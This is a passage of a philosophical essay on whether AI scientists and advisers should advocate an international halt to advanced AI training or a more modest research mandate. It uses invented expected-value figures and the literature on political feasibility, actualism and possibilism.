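In this example, the halt removes two-thirds of the risk and the mandate removes a tenth. The value of campaigning for either is the risk, times the share of it that the remedy removes, times how much the campaign raises the chance of adoption. If the risk doubles to 30 per cent and the shares stay the same, campaigning for the halt is worth 0.2 percentage points and campaigning for the mandate is worth 0.15, so the halt campaign is still worth a third more.

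The severity of the risk does determine whether a remedy does more good than harm. Suppose the halt would delay enough medicines and lose enough income to do as much harm as 4 percentage points of risk. At a risk of 15 per cent, the halt removes 10 points and is well worth adopting. At 3 per cent it removes only 2, and governments should reject it even if they could all agree to it. At 6 per cent, its benefit equals its harm. Just above that, the halt does so little net good that the mandate may again be the better remedy to advocate.

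The share of the risk that each remedy would remove may change if superintelligence is closer than people thought, because researchers may not finish in time. If the mandate would then remove only a thirtieth of the risk, campaigning for it would be worth 0.025 points, a quarter as much as campaigning for the halt.

### Attention, credibility and what people think possible

Campaigns compete for time. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, points out that actions can each be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, discusses a small group of American volunteers with day jobs, who may have to drop healthcare reform if they campaign to change the electoral system. If the scientist has time for only one campaign, choosing the halt gains 0.1 points but gives up 0.075, a net gain of only 0.025. Such trade-offs are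 a good reason to choose a year's work carefully, but they hardly count against signing a letter, which takes a few minutes.

Loss of credibility could matter more. If officials dismiss anyone who wants a halt as a crank, and the chance of the mandate falls from 40 to 33 per cent as a result, the scientist loses 0.105 points, slightly more than she gained by campaigning for the halt. The case for Hinton's caution depends on an effect like this, though Bengio kept his access to officials after he signed the 2023 letter.

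A bold request can also help a modest one. Officials who have just heard a call for a halt may find a research mandate mild by comparison, and if the mandate's chance of adoption rises by 2 points, that adds 0.03 points to the value of the bold campaign. Over time, people can also come to accept things that once seemed impossible. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, observes that a few hundred years ago somebody might have asked whether freeing the slaves was feasible, and that we now know it was. The example is encouraging but one-sided, because people are much more likely to remember the seemingly hopeless causes that succeeded than the ones that failed.

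A group of scientists also faces a different choice from one scientist. Suppose each of twenty scientists could raise the halt's chance by half a percentage point or the mandate's by 5 points. Each of them, deciding alone, would choose the mandate. But twelve are enough to raise the mandate's chance from 40 per cent to certainty, which cuts the risk by 0.9 points, and the other eight would add nothing by joining them. If those eight campaigned for the halt instead, they would raise its chance by 4 points and cut the risk by about another 0.4 points. It can therefore make sense for some experts to ask for what governments might accept while others ask for more, although there is no sign that Hinton and Bengio divided the work on purpose.

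### Feasible for whom

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people used the term too loosely for it to be much help in analysing policy. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, made it more precise with two tests. The first is pass or fail, and an outcome fails if an obstacle that nobody can overcome, such as a law of nature, stops a particular person or organisation from bringing it about. The second measures how likely that person or organisation would be to succeed if they tried, given obstacles that could change, such as a shortage of money or a hostile culture.

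A joint halt passes the yes-or-no test, since governments can physically switch chips off. When Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic", he could only have meant that it did very badly on the other test. Lawford-Smith thinks people should use that test to rank options, alongside desirability and risk, and not to rule any out. Other philosophers set a minimum. According to *Feasibility* (2016), an Oxford working paper, Brennan and Southwood call an action feasible if it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". In the invented example, an adviser who ruled out everything below such a minimum would reject the halt before finding out that it was the better cause.

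Both tests depend on who is trying. Silva counts other people's unwillingness as an obstacle, but not one's own. A campaigner for cheaper healthcare has to win over voters and politicians, while a senator who wants it to pass only has to vote for it. She may lose the next election as a result, but she is still able to vote for it.

How much to discount a remedy depends heavily on who is being advised. Suppose the halt's 2 per cent chance combines a 10 per cent chance that Washington makes Beijing a serious offer with a 20 per cent chance that Beijing then accepts and keeps its word. The scientist faces both obstacles, but the American president faces only the second, because he can decide to make the offer. For him the halt is worth 20 per cent of 10 points, or 2 points, while the mandate is worth at most 1.5 even if he is certain to get it through Congress. An adviser who told him that a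 halt had a 2 per cent chance would be counting his own reluctance to make the offer as a reason not to make it.

*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* contains the objection that judging feasibility by what would happen if people tried overlooks obstacles that stop them from trying at all. For example, a president can't offer a joint halt if nobody has suggested it to him. This obstacle is real, but an expert who leaves the halt out of his advice because presidents never try it contributes to the obstacle.

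### What people cannot do and what they will not do

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but he denies that the same goes for what they will not do. In his account, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. In his example, Bill is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish by the side of the road, but he still has a duty to stop, and he would have that duty even if everybody else were just as selfish.

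By the same reasoning, a government that could stop training advanced AI can't excuse itself from a duty to do so by saying that governments like power. Southwood disputes Estlund's argument about what human nature prevents people from bringing themselves to do, but the dispute hardly matters here because one president's dislike of regulation isn't part of human nature.

Rivalry is a better excuse for inaction than selfishness. Bill can make the road cleaner by putting his rubbish in a bin, whatever his neighbours do, but an American halt may achieve very little or leave the world worse off if China carries on training. Estlund's argument therefore does not show that the United States has a duty to stop alone. He calls practical proposals that ignore how people behave "worthless", and defends only the claim that a standard can be correct even if nobody will ever meet it.

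### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a standard example of somebody who will not do what he should. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), and Jackson and Pargetter used another in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In Estlund's retelling of the 1986 version, a journal asks Professor Procrastinate for a book review that he has a duty to write. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it. If he declines, the editor can ask someone else. The worst outcome is that he accepts and never writes it, which is what will happen if he accepts.

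Some philosophers, known as possibilists, think Professor Procrastinate should accept the invitation to review a book, because he could write the review. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, because he wouldn't write it. Yet Jackson and Pargetter also think he ought to accept and write it. They reconcile these views by arguing that a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do each of them. Estlund compares this to steak sauce, which is good to have with steak but not necessarily good to have without it.

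The point about steak sauce applies to a pause. Even if the United States and China ought to stop together, it doesn't follow that the United States ought to stop regardless of what China does. Hinton's remark about China's "big lead" is an argument only against the United States stopping alone.

The professor resembles a government that signs a halt and then abandons it. But he fails through his own conduct, whereas Hinton's obstacle was other people's conduct. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, shows why this difference matters by giving the professor an assistant who decides which requests to accept. She should decline because she knows he will put the work off. His habits don't excuse him, but she has to take them as given, as she would if the library were closed.

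Enoch thinks we should first ask "whose noncompliance and whose action". Hinton could not stop anybody training AI in Shanghai or California, so when he decided how to spend his own time, he was in the assistant's position and could treat governments' refusal to act as a fact. Other people's refusal to act can also add to a person's duties. In another of Enoch's examples, a swimmer beside a pool may leave a drowning child to the lifeguard, but has to jump in if he knows that the lifeguard won't. Scientists may likewise have more reason to work on safety themselves if governments refuse to act.

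### When the governments are listening

If the professor asks the assistant whether he ought to write the review, she no longer has her excuse. She can tell him to accept and write it on time, and add that he should at least decline if he isn't going to do that. But it wouldn't make sense for her to tell him that he needn't write it because he won't.

An adviser to a president is in the same position. If the president asks her whether to offer China a joint halt, she can properly say no because China would cheat, and she may be right. But telling him that he would never agree to it doesn't answer his question. She can still recommend a second-best measure in case he refuses, as long as she tells him it is second best. Otherwise he may think a research mandate worth 1.5 points is the most anybody could do.

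Commitments that outlast a president are harder to classify. A president may reasonably hesitate to sign an agreement that his successor would drop, because the successor's conduct is not his own. But dropping it would be a failing of the United States as a whole, like the professor's.

Advising both governments raises the question of whether they count as a single agent. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union can pick them all because it can decide as a group and direct its members. A single willing picker can't do so if the others refuse, and Lawford-Smith doesn't count such an uncoordinated crowd as an agent. The United States and China are currently between these two cases, since they have a channel for talking about AI but no way to make joint decisions. Each can still use the other's refusal as an excuse, though the excuse gets weaker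 as they become better able to decide together. Enoch thinks no general rule settles such mixed cases, and that one can only keep the different questions separate.

In 2023 Hinton was mostly talking to journalists and conference audiences, who could not have imposed a halt themselves. Wiens (2022) reviews the book *Agents of Change*, which argues that theories about how to fight injustice must be addressed to particular agents who can reduce it, and finds its case illuminating. Hinton's remark that a pause was unrealistic was not addressed to anyone in particular. It reasonably explained why he would not campaign for one, but it was much less reasonable as advice to a minister who happened to read it. By September 2026 he was briefing senators, and governments' unwillingness is a poor reason to leave a halt out of his advice to such listeners.

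### Safest, likeliest and next

An expert can say what would be safest, what will probably happen, or what to try next. Computer scientists know most about what would be safest, while arms-control negotiators know most about what governments will probably do. An adviser who recommends what to try next needs both kinds of knowledge, along with some idea of who is listening and how much influence the adviser has.

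At the conference in May 2023, Hinton distinguished the safest course from what he expected, saying that stopping might be sensible but would not happen. But when interviewers asked why he had not signed the letter, which called for action, he mostly repeated his forecast and rarely explained why signing would be useless or harmful. Bengio, who did sign, gave his reasons for making the request separately from his view that it was unlikely to be met.

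Hinton's critics also mix these statements up. Yudkowsky wants experts to say what would be safest. The campaigners who want every worried expert to call for a halt are asking for a recommendation, but even if a halt would be safest, it doesn't follow that each expert should use their influence to push for one. A sceptic who infers from Hinton's refusal that he never believed his own estimate treats his choice about what to try next as evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is. People who answer a proposal for a mutual pause by predicting that China will refuse usually haven't explained why America shouldn't make the offer.

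An adviser who thought a halt necessary but unlikely could begin by asking the president to fund research on better ways to verify compliance, rather than recommending either the halt or the modest substitute. In the invented example, Beijing would accept a serious American offer and keep its word 20 per cent of the time. If better verification raised that to 40 per cent, the halt would be worth 4 points to the president instead of 2.
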